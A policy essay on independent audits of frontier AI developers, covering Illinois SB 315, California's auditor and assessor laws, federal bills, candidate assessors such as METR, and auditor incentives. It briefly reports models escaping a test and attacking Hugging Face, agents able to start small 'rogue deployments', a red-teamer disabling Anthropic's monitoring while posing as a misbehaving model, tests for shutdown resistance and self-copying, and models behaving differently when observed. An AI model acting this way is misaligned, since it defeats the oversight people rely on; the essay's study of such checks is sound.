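Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, usually called SB 315, into law on 6 July 2026. The state House had passed it 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, and both OpenAI and Anthropic supported it, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. The National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* estimates that it covers only a handful of developers today and may cover more as computing gets cheaper.

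From 1 January 2028, the statute requires each large developer to hire a third party every year for "an independent audit of compliance" with its section on safety frameworks. The auditor's report must state whether the developer complied and make recommendations (DLA Piper, 2026). The developer publishes a redacted summary, and the full report goes to the state's Attorney General and its emergency management agency.

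The auditor compares what a developer did with what it was supposed to do. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test every new model for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and to add safeguards if the model scores above a threshold. The auditor can establish whether the developer ran the tests and added any safeguards they called for. The audit duty does not require the auditor to rerun the tests or judge whether the threshold is sensible, although the auditor could raise such points in the recommendations. A developer that carefully follows a lax framework could therefore get a better report than one that sometimes breaks a strict framework.

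The law limits this problem by prescribing what a framework must contain. Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* lists, among other items, thresholds for catastrophic risk, the safeguards that apply at each threshold, the security of unreleased models and the risks of using a model inside the company. The framework must also describe how the developer uses independent third parties to evaluate catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of its safeguards. That comes close to requiring developers to commission outside evaluations, but how much evaluation they must promise is less clear, and the Attorney General or a court may have to decide.

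TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected to the audit. Its representative Ninia Linero told a committee that the bill would make private firms reach "highly subjective determinations" about safety without national standards or certification. The objection would be stronger if auditors had to certify that a model was safe. In a compliance audit, they check against a document, as financial auditors do, though they will still have to use judgement when commitments are vaguely worded. Daniel Didech, the bill's sponsor in the House, replied that small specialist firms and the large international accounting firms could do the work. CBS News reports that later amendments clarified the auditors' qualifications and the contents of the audit, and moved the start from 2027 to 2028.

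Some parts of the law begin earlier, on 1 January 2027. From then, developers must file annual statements about their ownership and contacts, and they may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk or about their compliance with their frameworks. The duties to publish a framework and to report serious incidents begin in 2028, along with the audits. Developers will then have 72 hours to report an incident, or 24 if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Only the Attorney General can enforce the law, so a person harmed by a model cannot sue under it. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold, $3 million is 0.6% of a year's revenue, and for the largest developers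 it is a far smaller share.

### New York and the first California law

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and amended in March 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to report serious incidents within 72 hours. Neither it nor California's SB 53 requires an outside audit. According to Latham & Watkins, the Illinois audit has no counterpart in either state.

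SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026 (Legislative Analyst's Office, *A.G. File No. 2025-034*, 2026). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains the reasoning behind it. Because companies hold most of the technical expertise, the law leaves companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while giving government bodies the means to verify their claims. The disclosures should also give legislators better evidence for future laws. However, a government office has to do the verifying, and the law does not require developers to pay a specialist to help, which is a weakness for independent evaluation.

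SB 53 can make a developer's voluntary commitment to outside evaluation binding. The law requires a large developer to publish a framework and follow it. If the developer commits in its framework to outside testing of every flagship model, it must arrange those tests or risk a penalty. It can avoid that risk by committing to less, or by revising the framework and publishing its reasons.

In the findings attached to the law, California's legislators acknowledged that models they had left out, whether from smaller companies or behind the frontier, may in future pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation (reproduced in Emerging Technology Observatory, *California SB 53*, 2025). A revenue threshold is especially likely to miss a small company with a dangerous model, because a company can build a capable model before earning anything from it.

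AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting as the common core of the three states' laws. All three laws cover the same few developers, and the National Law Review advises companies to build one compliance system that satisfies every state. A developer is unlikely to write a separate framework for Illinois, so the Illinois auditor will probably examine practices that the developer applies to its models everywhere. The Illinois audit requirement could therefore have a national effect, though only Illinois officials would be entitled to the full report.

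### Regulating auditors before requiring audits

On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two more acts, SB 813 by Senator Jerry McNerney and AB 1405 by Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. They are meant to stop AI companies from being solely responsible for evaluating their own technology, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Neither act requires any developer to obtain an audit, despite that headline, as Mondaq explains. Under SB 813, companies will be evaluated only if they agree to it, though McNerney told an event in New York that they were now on notice "that they're going to be evaluated by folks that understand the process", according to Jefferson Public Radio.

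California's SB 813 creates state-approved assessors called independent verification organizations (IVOs). An applicant must show expertise in assessing AI risks and in identifying the measures and methods an assessment should be based on. The state's Government Operations Agency sets the criteria and can suspend or end a designation. Each IVO reports annually to the agency and the legislature on its methods, governance and funding sources. Using an IVO may help a developer in court, because the act makes an audit relevant but not conclusive in a lawsuit over harm.

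The act is much weaker than the bill McNerney started with. Originally, the Attorney General would have designated private bodies for three years at a time to certify AI models and to withdraw certification from models that failed their requirements, according to the successive versions collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). A later version replaced certification with a state commission that would write the standards for assessments, but the final act dropped the commission too. Instead, the Government Operations Agency convenes working groups to help identify standards and reports their findings to the legislature. California will therefore approve assessors without having anyone certify models, and it has no dedicated body to write the standards that Schruers said should come first.

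The agency must also spare companies repeated work by accepting earlier audits that meet substantially similar requirements. Mondaq gives ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, as one possible source of such audits. Part of the evidence in an SB 813 assessment could therefore come from a review of management processes in which nobody tested a model.

AB 1405 applies to a wider group. From 1 January 2029, nobody in California may offer, sell or conduct a covered AI audit without registering. A covered audit examines the controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law, and it can be one the company commissions voluntarily to check its compliance. An early draft on LegiPlex, a database of legislation, would have covered only audits that a state statute required. That would have left the act with little to regulate while California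 did not require frontier developers to be audited.

A review of whether a developer follows its SB 53 framework should fall within that definition. A test of how well a model can attack a computer network may not, because it measures the model, not the company's controls. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol seems closer to such a test than to a compliance audit. If regulators read the definition narrowly, some of the best-known evaluators could keep working in California without registering, while accounting firms that check paperwork would have to register.

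Registered auditors must meet independence rules, keep their records and report in a set format. Each report must state the audit's scope and objectives, the results with supporting documentation, remedies for any deficiencies, and whether the company followed its own safety standards. It must also describe the audit's limitations, which partly addresses Newsom's earlier worry about false security.

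### Executive Order N-9-26

Nine days after signing the two acts, Newsom ordered state officials to carry them out sooner. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 May 2027 to publish the application requirements and criteria for IVOs, eight months before SB 813's deadline of 1 January 2028.

Mondaq gives the registry's deadline as 1 May 2027 in one place and 1 December 2027 in another. The order supports the December date, because it requires the agency to complete subdivision (a) of section 11549.82 of the Government Code, the part of AB 1405 that sets up the enrolment of auditors, by then. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* separates the two dates in the same way. Auditors will have about 13 months between the registry's deadline and the day registration becomes compulsory.

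The order directs state agencies and places no new duties on developers, but it calls for advice on four possible changes to the law. The first would embed IVOs in the laboratories of all large frontier developers for periodic audits and evaluations. The second would have outsiders verify the frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that companies already file. The third would require a "kill switch" and have an IVO keep checking that it works. The fourth would widen the definition of a reportable incident to include loss of control over a model.

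### California's plan for compulsory assessment

The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, is dated 16 November 2026, and Newsom released it two days later. The Government Operations Agency wrote it with the state's emergency services office and four outside experts: Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. It recommends that the state require developers to submit to independent assessment, which no California law yet does.

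The state would first set minimum standards for safety, security and transparency. Licensed IVOs would then turn those standards into test procedures and apply them continuously, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays a report by the Turkish agency Anadolu. Developers would have to give the IVOs sufficient access to their models, and regulators would receive the unredacted findings. Assessment would begin during training, so it would cover models that a company uses internally but has not yet sold.

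Unlike the Illinois audit, in which the developer writes most of the standard that the auditor applies, the California plan has the state write a minimum standard for the assessor to test against. A developer therefore could not improve its result by promising less. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours and supports the plan, says companies would carry the burden of proving compliance. If a company failed to do so, a court could bar it from developing its models further until it did.

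CalMatters reports several supporting measures. Developers would have 48 hours to report a critical safety incident, instead of the 15 days SB 53 now allows. They would also have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. The state could consider assigning assessors to companies, and it could fund CalCompute, a public computing service, through a surcharge on the fees companies pay auditors. The surcharge would raise the price of each assessment, an odd choice when assessors are already scarce, though it might eventually give researchers outside the companies more computing power.

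The plan would also require each developer to have a way to shut its models down in an emergency, and an assessor would check that it works. According to Wiblin, developers would have to test for failures such as a model resisting shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. State officials could order an immediate halt if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe. They would have to use the least restrictive measure that dealt with the threat, and the developer could challenge the order in court. Under a separate power, the state could cap the use of AI to build more capable AI. The Governor of California presents the plan as an alternative to the voluntary approach in Washington.

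None of this is binding without new legislation. Legislators were due back in Sacramento on 7 December 2026 and could introduce bills from then. Newsom leaves office in January, and his successor, Xavier Becerra, welcomed the report. Wiblin notes that Becerra named the standards, independent verification, incident reporting and shutdown powers, but not the cap on AI-driven development, which is the most restrictive part of the plan. The assessment duty therefore looks more likely to survive than the cap.

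Timing is a greater difficulty. An ordinary law passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028, the same month as the Illinois audits. California could act sooner with an urgency measure, which takes effect as soon as the governor signs it but needs two-thirds of both houses. Democrats hold more than two-thirds of the seats, so one could pass, but a bill that needs nearly all of their votes will probably have to be milder. The governor could instead call a special session, in which a simple majority is enough, but the law would take effect about three months after the session ended. Either route would also need designated assessors, and the state does not have to publish its criteria for them until May 2027. Wiblin also expects court challenges over free speech, California's power to regulate beyond its borders, and whether a shutdown order gives a company due process.

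### Promises and bills in Washington

No federal law requires independent evaluation of frontier models. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that calls for internal controls, a board committee and an outside auditor. Its main addition to the state laws is an earlier deadline, since a company that kept its promise to hire an auditor by the end of December would have one a year before Illinois law required one.

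Three bills would replace the promise with a duty, and their sponsors disagree about who should do the assessing.

| Proposal or promise | Who it covers | Who would assess | Legal force at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* | Large frontier developers | Assessors licensed by California | None without state legislation |
| White House accord | Six signatories | An outside auditor chosen by the company | None; voluntary |
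| FRONTIER Act | Developers, with duties that depend on size | Independent auditors | None; a bill in the House |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Developers of models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations | The Department of Energy | None; a bill in the Senate |
| Gottheimer bill | Developers of advanced models | The National Security Agency | None; a bill in the House |

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. According to the National Law Review, the bill would require model cards, risk-management frameworks with annual reviews, independent audits, and reports of critical incidents within 24 hours. It would apply one national standard, with heavier duties for larger developers. Of the three bills, it is the closest to the Illinois law, because private auditors would conduct the audits and the government would oversee the system.

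In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that would have the Department of Energy run a testing programme for advanced AI models. Developers could not deploy an advanced model without taking part, and they would have to give the department any information it requested, which could include the model's weights. A developer that broke the rule would be fined at least $1 million a day. The total would exceed the largest Illinois penalty by the fourth day, so the fines might deter even a large developer. The bill also avoids the problem of assessors who depend on their clients for work, but it relies on one government department to have enough skilled staff and to keep copies of very valuable models secure.

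The AI Kill Switch Act, sponsored by Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, was introduced on the same day as the FRONTIER Act but deals more with emergencies than with assessment. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order developers to slow or shut down systems capable of catastrophic harm. It would also require developers to preserve forensic records of incidents, which could give later investigators better evidence than a company's own summary.

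The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then will lapse and would have to be reintroduced. The most important provision for state laws is the FRONTIER Act's national standard, because a federal law that overrode them could remove Illinois's audit requirement before the first audit took place. Wiblin reports hearing in Washington that such an override was very unlikely for the rest of the session, and he doubts that the next Congress will have the votes for it. He campaigns for strong state rules, so he may be more confident than the evidence warrants.

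Outside the United States and the EU, support for independent evaluation has so far taken the form of an international joint statement, which does not oblige its supporters to pass a law. Nearly 30 countries backed the statement, according to a Finnish foreign ministry count cited by Jefferson Public Radio. The station's introduction goes further and says that dozens of countries want mandatory audits, but a government can support independent evaluation and still leave it voluntary, as the White House accord does.

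## Who could do the assessing

Illinois will let each developer hire its own auditor, California's officials want to license assessors, and two bills in Congress would give the job to the Department of Energy or the National Security Agency. The choice is difficult partly because no existing body is good at everything an assessor must do. A government laboratory can use secret intelligence about weapons but may struggle to hire engineers. A nonprofit may have many engineers, but it has no right to see anything. Accounting firms have plenty of staff but less experience with frontier models, and unaffiliated researchers can test only what the public can use.

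| | State bodies | Specialist evaluators, mostly nonprofits | Commercial or licensed auditors | Independent researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal power to see a model | In the EU, yes; in the UK and US, no | None | Only what a law or contract grants | None; many developers' terms forbid the work |
| Strongest expertise | Threats to national security | Behaviour and abilities of frontier models | Records, controls and procedures | Whatever field the researcher knows |
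| Classified knowledge | Yes, for staff with clearance | Only for individuals with clearance | Only for individuals with clearance | No |
| Capacity | Depends on budget and pay | Small: METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff | Large at accounting firms, small at AI start-ups | Thousands of people with little computing power |
| Speed | Slow to hire and expand | Quick, if the developer allows time | Quick to expand if demand is steady | Usually has to wait for release |
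| Whom they answer to | Ministers and legislatures | Boards and donors | Clients, and a licensing authority if there is one | Employers or funders, if any |

### State bodies

Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the EU AI Office can compel a developer to give it access to a model. The UK AI Security Institute, part of the British science ministry, needs the developer's agreement. So does the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, which evaluates models for the federal government. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) reports that in May CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to those it had with Anthropic and OpenAI. A later executive order on evaluating frontier models and giving the government early access also kept participation voluntary, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill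 yet may not get far*.

American developers may still find it hard to refuse. In June 2026 the White House told OpenAI not to release GPT-5.6 to the public yet, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly told staff that the government would approve access to the preview one customer at a time. Hashim, in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, calls this a de facto licensing regime and notes that officials had no defined standard for what makes a model safe to release. A developer can therefore face strong political pressure with no written test to pass or dispute.

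State bodies can offer classified knowledge, which the other possible assessors mostly can't. Officials with clearance can compare a model's answers with what their government knows about real weapons programmes. The European Commission has no intelligence service of its own, so its AI Office would need member states to share such knowledge, but the Office has no legal power to require this.

Skilled staff are harder to get. Hatheway writes that nearly 70% of people with new doctorates in AI go straight into the private sector, which pays more than universities can. Governments have the same problem. Public ownership doesn't guarantee good testing either. The UK institute has acknowledged "errors" in its evaluations of Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents, according to Antena 3's *Coșmarul AI-ului scăpat de sub control*, a Romanian report that draws on Politico.

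Critics also doubt that a state body would be independent. Hatheway was responding to reports that the White House might have a working group of officials and industry executives design the review of new models, perhaps with intelligence agencies in charge. She notes that CAISI calls itself industry's "primary point of contact" in government and concentrates on national security, which leaves out privacy and the reliability of information. CAISI's standing in Washington also looks weak. Industry sources told the *New York Times* that the administration had sidelined it, and Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* reports that its head, Chris Fall, resigned after three months.

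Companies can also influence an assessor by shaping which risks it examines. Sarah Shoker, former head of OpenAI's geopolitics team, says in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026) that talk of existential risk draws attention away from present dangers, such as the military use of AI. An assessor that based its agenda on the companies' warnings could do honest work and still miss harms the companies would rather not discuss.

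This objection is strong against CAISI as it stands, because it relies on voluntary access and its leaders keep changing. It would be weaker against a body with a broad legal remit, published methods and a secure budget. A discussion draft by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, who later introduced the FRONTIER Act, would have formally authorised CAISI and given it $100 million a year. A statute can't stop a president from appointing a compliant director, which is a good reason to have assessors outside the government as well.

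### METR and other specialist evaluators

The strength of specialist groups such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce is technical skill, some of which their staff gained at the companies they now assess. METR's staff include former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026).

Of the three, METR has the most funding that is easy to document. CNBC reports that in August 2026 METR announced about $71 million in commitments from the previous six months, while its most recent tax filing showed $13.6 million in contributions for all of 2024. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the growth, because donors may pay a commitment over several years. According to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), an earlier group of donors had provided about $17 million for its work. That exceeds the total contributions METR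 recorded in 2024, so at least part of the grant must belong to other years.

METR is funded mainly by donations and takes no money from AI companies, though they give it free use of their models. Investors are also funding evaluation. Vals AI, a for-profit start-up that builds tests for particular industries, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round.

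METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said that it struggles to hire enough researchers despite its fundraising (Business Standard, *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*). In October 2026, six METR employees began working inside Anthropic (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Placing six people at each of five developers would take 30 employees, more than half of METR's full-time staff of fewer than 50.

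A small expert group can nevertheless work quickly and learn a lot when companies give it access. After OpenAI's models broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, two METR employees and a contractor worked on the inquiry that explained how it happened. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR used the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and saw unpublished information about how the companies used them. It concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without anyone's knowledge or permission, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls this the most rigorous independent assessment of its kind. METR is judging its own work, but few outsiders can have seen as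 much of four rival companies.

All four companies had agreed to take part. Miles Brundage, who spent seven years at OpenAI, told Fortune (2026) that nobody forces developers to do so. METR's president, Chris Painter, says it is accountable to "the public and the public's well-being", but the public has no formal power to dismiss its board or order it to examine a neglected risk.

Security is another limit. In March 2026, attackers stole a METR key for accessing public models. METR (2026) describes this and one other incident that year, and believes the attackers reached no sensitive information in either case. A government would want stronger security than a small nonprofit normally has before giving such a group classified material or access to a company's model weights.

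State bodies already rely on these groups. The UK AI Security Institute helps to fund METR. The European AI Office, the only one of the three public bodies with compulsory powers, pays METR for technical advice on assessing whether humans could lose control of AI.

### Competing verifiers under a public licence

Commercial firms could supply more assessors. The large accounting firms already know how to inspect a company's records. Anthropic is bringing in staff from Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, to test its safeguards. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist who helped write California's November report, has long argued for a market in private regulators that the government licenses and supervises. Fathom, a policy nonprofit, proposed a version of this for AI in June 2025.

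Under a licensing scheme, the government decides what result it wants, for example that a model should not give meaningful help to someone building a chemical weapon. It licenses private verifiers, which work out how to test for that result. Developers hire one of them, by choice or because the law requires it, and the government withdraws the licence of any verifier that does poor work. California's SB 813 sets up a voluntary version of this. The Obernolte-Trahan discussion draft would have gone further by requiring frontier developers to hire a verifier licensed by CAISI. Unlike an Illinois auditor, the verifier would have judged whether a developer's precautions against catastrophic risk were adequate.

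Competition might raise standards because a verifier with a better or cheaper test would win business, whereas a government department has less reason to replace a test it has already written. Verifiers could also sell to insurers, and an insurer that would have to pay for a disaster has good reason to prefer a strict verifier. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that insurers cannot yet assess catastrophic AI risks because they lack a trusted third party to do it.

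A developer that pays for its own assessment may look for an easy one, and verifiers would then compete to be lenient. Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, told CNBC that without government oversight verifiers could "start rubber-stamping stuff" to keep their clients. He proposes licensing them to prevent this.

Licensing private verifiers works only if the authority can tell good verification from bad, and that will be harder for AI than for most trades. A bad building inspector is eventually found out when buildings crack, but AI catastrophes may be so rare that a careless verifier would keep a clean record for years. The authority would have to repeat some of the verifiers' tests itself, or give them models with known faults and see who finds them. Private verifiers would reduce the testing the state has to do, but it would still need skilled engineers to check their work.

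### Independent researchers

A commissioned evaluator tests for risks that somebody has already thought of. Researchers, journalists and ordinary users come across the others, often while using a released product for something its developer never tried. A nurse may notice that a model gives bad advice about a drug interaction, or a speaker of a minority language may find that a safeguard fails in that language. Unaffiliated testers may also see more typical behaviour, because Transluce found that models tend to be more cautious with employees of AI companies.

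A legal safe harbour and coordinated flaw disclosure would make this work safer and more useful. The safe harbour would protect researchers from bans and lawsuits, usually on condition that they act in good faith, leave other people's data alone and report what they find. It could be written into a company's terms or into a statute. A statute would protect researchers better, because a company can withdraw its own promise, and that promise never covers a rival's models. Under coordinated flaw disclosure, the researcher reports a flaw privately, and a coordinator checks that it is real and alerts every affected developer. The developers then get time to fix it before the details become public.

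Software companies already pay outside researchers to find security flaws. Google alone paid them $12 million in one year, according to a talk by Longpre and colleagues. For most AI flaws that are not conventional security holes, researchers have no safe harbour and little chance of a reward, though OpenAI and Anthropic have started to offer bounties.

Copying the system for reporting software flaws will not be enough, because an AI model may misbehave in one conversation and not in the next. Rumman Chowdhury made this point at the workshop reported by Stanford HAI, adding that it is often hard to identify the harm or its cause, which makes it harder to fix. A useful report would therefore need to include the number of attempts, how many produced the fault, and the version of the model.

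Independent researchers can't replace the other assessors. They rarely see unreleased models, and many academics depend on AI companies to do their research because, by Hatheway's figures, companies own nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power. Companies also hire the best critics. According to Hashim's newsletter, an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times as much as a typical American professor of philosophy, politics or economics. Nobody assigns independent researchers their work, so a serious risk may go unexamined because no volunteer found it interesting.

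### Lessons from aircraft, nuclear plants and radios

In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) looked for guidance in eight American fields and the EU's regime for large online platforms. They divided each audit into three jobs (developing the test, collecting the evidence and judging it) and compared who did each job with how critical the field was. By "critical" they mean that outsiders could suffer serious harm, the risks are uncertain, claims are costly to verify, and the audit exposes sensitive information.

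Governments were more involved where these conditions held. In aviation, public officials take a large part in collecting the evidence, judging it and supervising the process. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence under government supervision, because the possible harm is small and there are too many devices for officials to test.

Stein and colleagues turn this pattern into a three-step decision. A policymaker first asks how critical an audit is. Independence matters most if the audit is highly critical; otherwise, the policymaker asks who has the staff, skill and access to do it efficiently, especially when there are many audits to do. The policymaker then chooses an assessor with the right qualities. For AI, Stein and colleagues conclude that public bodies should take part directly in the most dangerous tests, particularly those that need deep access to a model.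 Private auditors under public supervision could review governance and security and run standard tests through an ordinary interface.

Their evidence shows how governments divide the work but, as they acknowledge, doesn't show that the division is effective. A heavily public regime can fail badly. American aviation officials certified the Boeing 737 MAX before two of the aircraft crashed. AI's place on the scale is also uncertain. The average of all the factors they scored runs from 1 to 3, and advanced AI could fall anywhere from 1.7 to 2.86. Cybersecurity scores 1.86 for power grids and 2.66 for nuclear plants, so AI could rank below both or above both, depending on what one believes about its dangers.

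The argument is less decisive than its three steps make it seem because of that range, but I think the argument could still help a policymaker who is unsure about the danger.

Uncertainty counts towards criticality in the scheme, so not knowing how dangerous the models are is a reason to begin with public assessors. Private firms can take on more of the work later, as they did in several of the case studies, including aviation and medical products. Officials in those fields learned from years of access and wrote clearer guidelines before handing over more of the auditing.

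Beginning with public assessors would take a lot of people. Stein and colleagues estimate that a country the size of the United States would need hundreds of public staff for AI auditing, with up to a dozen auditors on a single threat. They scaled the number of officials in other fields to an American AI industry worth $25 billion in 2024. The estimate is 600 to 900 staff based on aviation, 100 to 200 based on medical devices, and 1,250 to 2,000 based on nuclear cybersecurity. The method is rough, since only 40 officials work in nuclear cybersecurity. Even the lowest estimate, 100, is at least twice METR's full-time staff.

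### A biological-weapons test and a review of safety procedures

Suppose an assessor must find out whether a new model could help a small group make a biological weapon. The assessor needs to know which steps most would-be attackers fail at in order to design the test, and some of that knowledge may be classified. It also needs virologists and a version of the model without its usual safeguards to collect the evidence. The results could themselves guide attackers. The test is critical in every sense Stein and colleagues use. There are also few enough frontier developers for a public team to cover them all.

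Stein and colleagues' argument for public assessors is strong here, but it doesn't justify leaving the whole test to the state, because SecureBio already has relevant skills and the public may never see a classified finding. It would be better for a government team to design the most sensitive parts and judge the results, while cleared outside specialists help run the tests. A nonprofit could separately run and publish a less sensitive test, giving the public some check on the official conclusion. Stein and colleagues also suggest that senior staff from the developer might join the official team. Those staff know the model best, so it makes sense for them to help collect evidence, but they should have no part in judging that evidence.

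In a review of a company's safety procedures, the assessor checks whether the developer ran the tests it promised, who approved the release and whether staff reported incidents. Most of the evidence is in documents and interviews, and commercial auditors do similar work in other industries. Stein and colleagues would give this job to private firms under public supervision, which is probably right for most of it.

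However, documents can show that a safeguard exists without showing that it works. During METR's work for the Frontier Risk Report, one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic posing as a misbehaving AI model, and disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort. An auditor who only confirmed that the monitors were switched on would have missed this weakness. METR adds that monitors that also read the researcher's notes would have caught the researcher almost at once, so a current model would find it very hard to do the same.

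A licensed commercial auditor should therefore lead the review and bring in specialists to attack the most important safeguards. A public standard should determine whether the company's own risk thresholds are strict enough, because a private auditor has no special authority to decide how much danger other people should accept. After release, researchers protected by a safe harbour can look for failures that both the weapons test and the review missed, and a disclosure system can send their reports to the regulator as well as the developer.

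The EU could adopt most of this under its existing powers, since the Commission may appoint outside experts to evaluate a model. Britain and the United States would first have to give a public body the right to examine a model. Illinois could try the mixed review as soon as its audits begin in 2028, if the large firms that win the contracts agree to share the work with people who know how to break the safeguards.

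## How payment, appointment and personal ties affect independence

From 2028, Illinois will require each large developer to hire an auditor every year. An auditor will usually want to be hired again, and the developer it has just audited will make that decision. This gives the auditor a reason to test a little less or to word a finding more gently, which it may do without noticing.

Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October 2026 that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies keep working with them, according to CalMatters. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote California's law on AI auditors, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators say they must be careful because they hope the companies will invite them again. Neither named a finding that an assessor had softened, so their remarks are evidence that assessors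 feel pressure, but not that it has changed any result.

Saurous's remark is notable because METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it does need their permission to see unreleased models. Brundage and colleagues likewise write that because developers take part voluntarily, an assessor that wants to see the next model may avoid findings that would annoy the developer. Developers and assessors also negotiate nearly all their contracts privately, one at a time, and regulators and the public rarely see the terms. An outsider therefore can't tell how much influence a developer had over a particular report.

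### What an adverse report costs the assessor

A short calculation makes the incentive clearer. All its figures are invented.

Suppose an assessor has found a serious fault in a model and can write either an adverse report that discloses it or a mild report that omits it. Let r<sub>0</sub> be the chance that the developer rehires the assessor after the mild report, r<sub>1</sub> the chance after the adverse report, and V the value of the further work. The adverse report then has an expected cost to the assessor of (r<sub>0</sub> − r<sub>1</sub>)V. If the chances are 0.9 and 0.5 and the further work is worth $6 million, the expected cost is 0.4 × $6 million, or $2.4 million.

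An assessor that hides the fault also risks a penalty P if somebody discovers it later. If the probability of discovery is d, hiding the fault costs dP on average, so reporting it costs less only if dP is greater than (r<sub>0</sub> − r<sub>1</sub>)V. With a probability of discovery of 0.1, the penalty would have to exceed $24 million, which is more than METR received in contributions in the whole of 2024. A small assessor could not pay that much, and a fine larger than everything it owns deters it no more than bankruptcy would. Regulators therefore can't rely on heavy fines alone, and also have to reduce the cost of an adverse report or raise the chance of discovery.

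| Arrangement (invented figures) | r<sub>0</sub> | r<sub>1</sub> | V | d | Cost of an adverse report | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer chooses the assessor | 0.9 | 0.5 | $6 million | 0.1 | $2.4 million | $24 million |
| Developer also buys consulting from it | 0.9 | 0.5 | $12 million | 0.1 | $4.8 million | $48 million |
| A third party assigns the assessor | 0.9 | 0.85 | $6 million | 0.1 | $0.3 million | $3 million |
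| Developer chooses, but a second body repeats some of the work | 0.9 | 0.5 | $6 million | 0.4 | $2.4 million | $6 million |
| Assignment and repeat checks | 0.9 | 0.85 | $6 million | 0.4 | $0.3 million | $0.75 million |

If an agency assigned the assessors and had no preference for mild reports, r<sub>0</sub> and r<sub>1</sub> would be equal and an assessor would lose nothing by filing an adverse report. The table shows a gap of 0.05 between them because a developer could still complain to the agency about an assessor it disliked. Repeat checks raise d, and the value of 0.4 assumes that a second body rechecks half of all reports and finds a hidden fault eight times out of ten.

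The two measures work better together than the last row suggests. If the agency also stops giving work to any assessor it catches hiding a fault, the chance of further work after a dishonest mild report falls from 0.9 to 0.54, because the assessor escapes detection only 60% of the time. The chance after an honest adverse report is still 0.85. Reporting honestly is now worth $1.86 million more to the assessor than hiding the fault, before counting any fine.

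V is hard to estimate. Only a few developers buy this kind of work, and the others will hear about a harsh report on one of them, so V may include contracts with all of them. For a nonprofit that refuses fees, V is mostly the chance to study the next model.

The calculation also treats softening a report as a deliberate choice. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites psychological research suggesting that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. If so, penalties will deter less than the calculation suggests, because people don't weigh the penalty for something they don't know they are doing. The calculation also leaves out two things that discourage softening: professional pride and customers who would prefer a strict assessor. Other industries offer some evidence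 about which of these forces is stronger.

### Enron's auditor and the bond raters

The accounting firm Arthur Andersen audited Enron and also earned millions of dollars from it in consulting fees. Andersen ignored signs of fraud to avoid upsetting a valuable client, according to *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025). The consulting increased V, as in the second row of the table.

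Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which restricts the other services that auditors may sell to the companies they audit. The act also put auditors of public companies under a nonprofit board that decides who may audit, investigates complaints and sets fines. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission testified in favour of making companies change their auditor regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea, and it let companies continue to pay their own auditors.

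Credit-rating agencies had a similar conflict. Before the 2008 financial crisis, sellers of bonds paid for the ratings and could shop around for the one they wanted. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, told Jefferson Public Radio that AI audits could develop the same problem.

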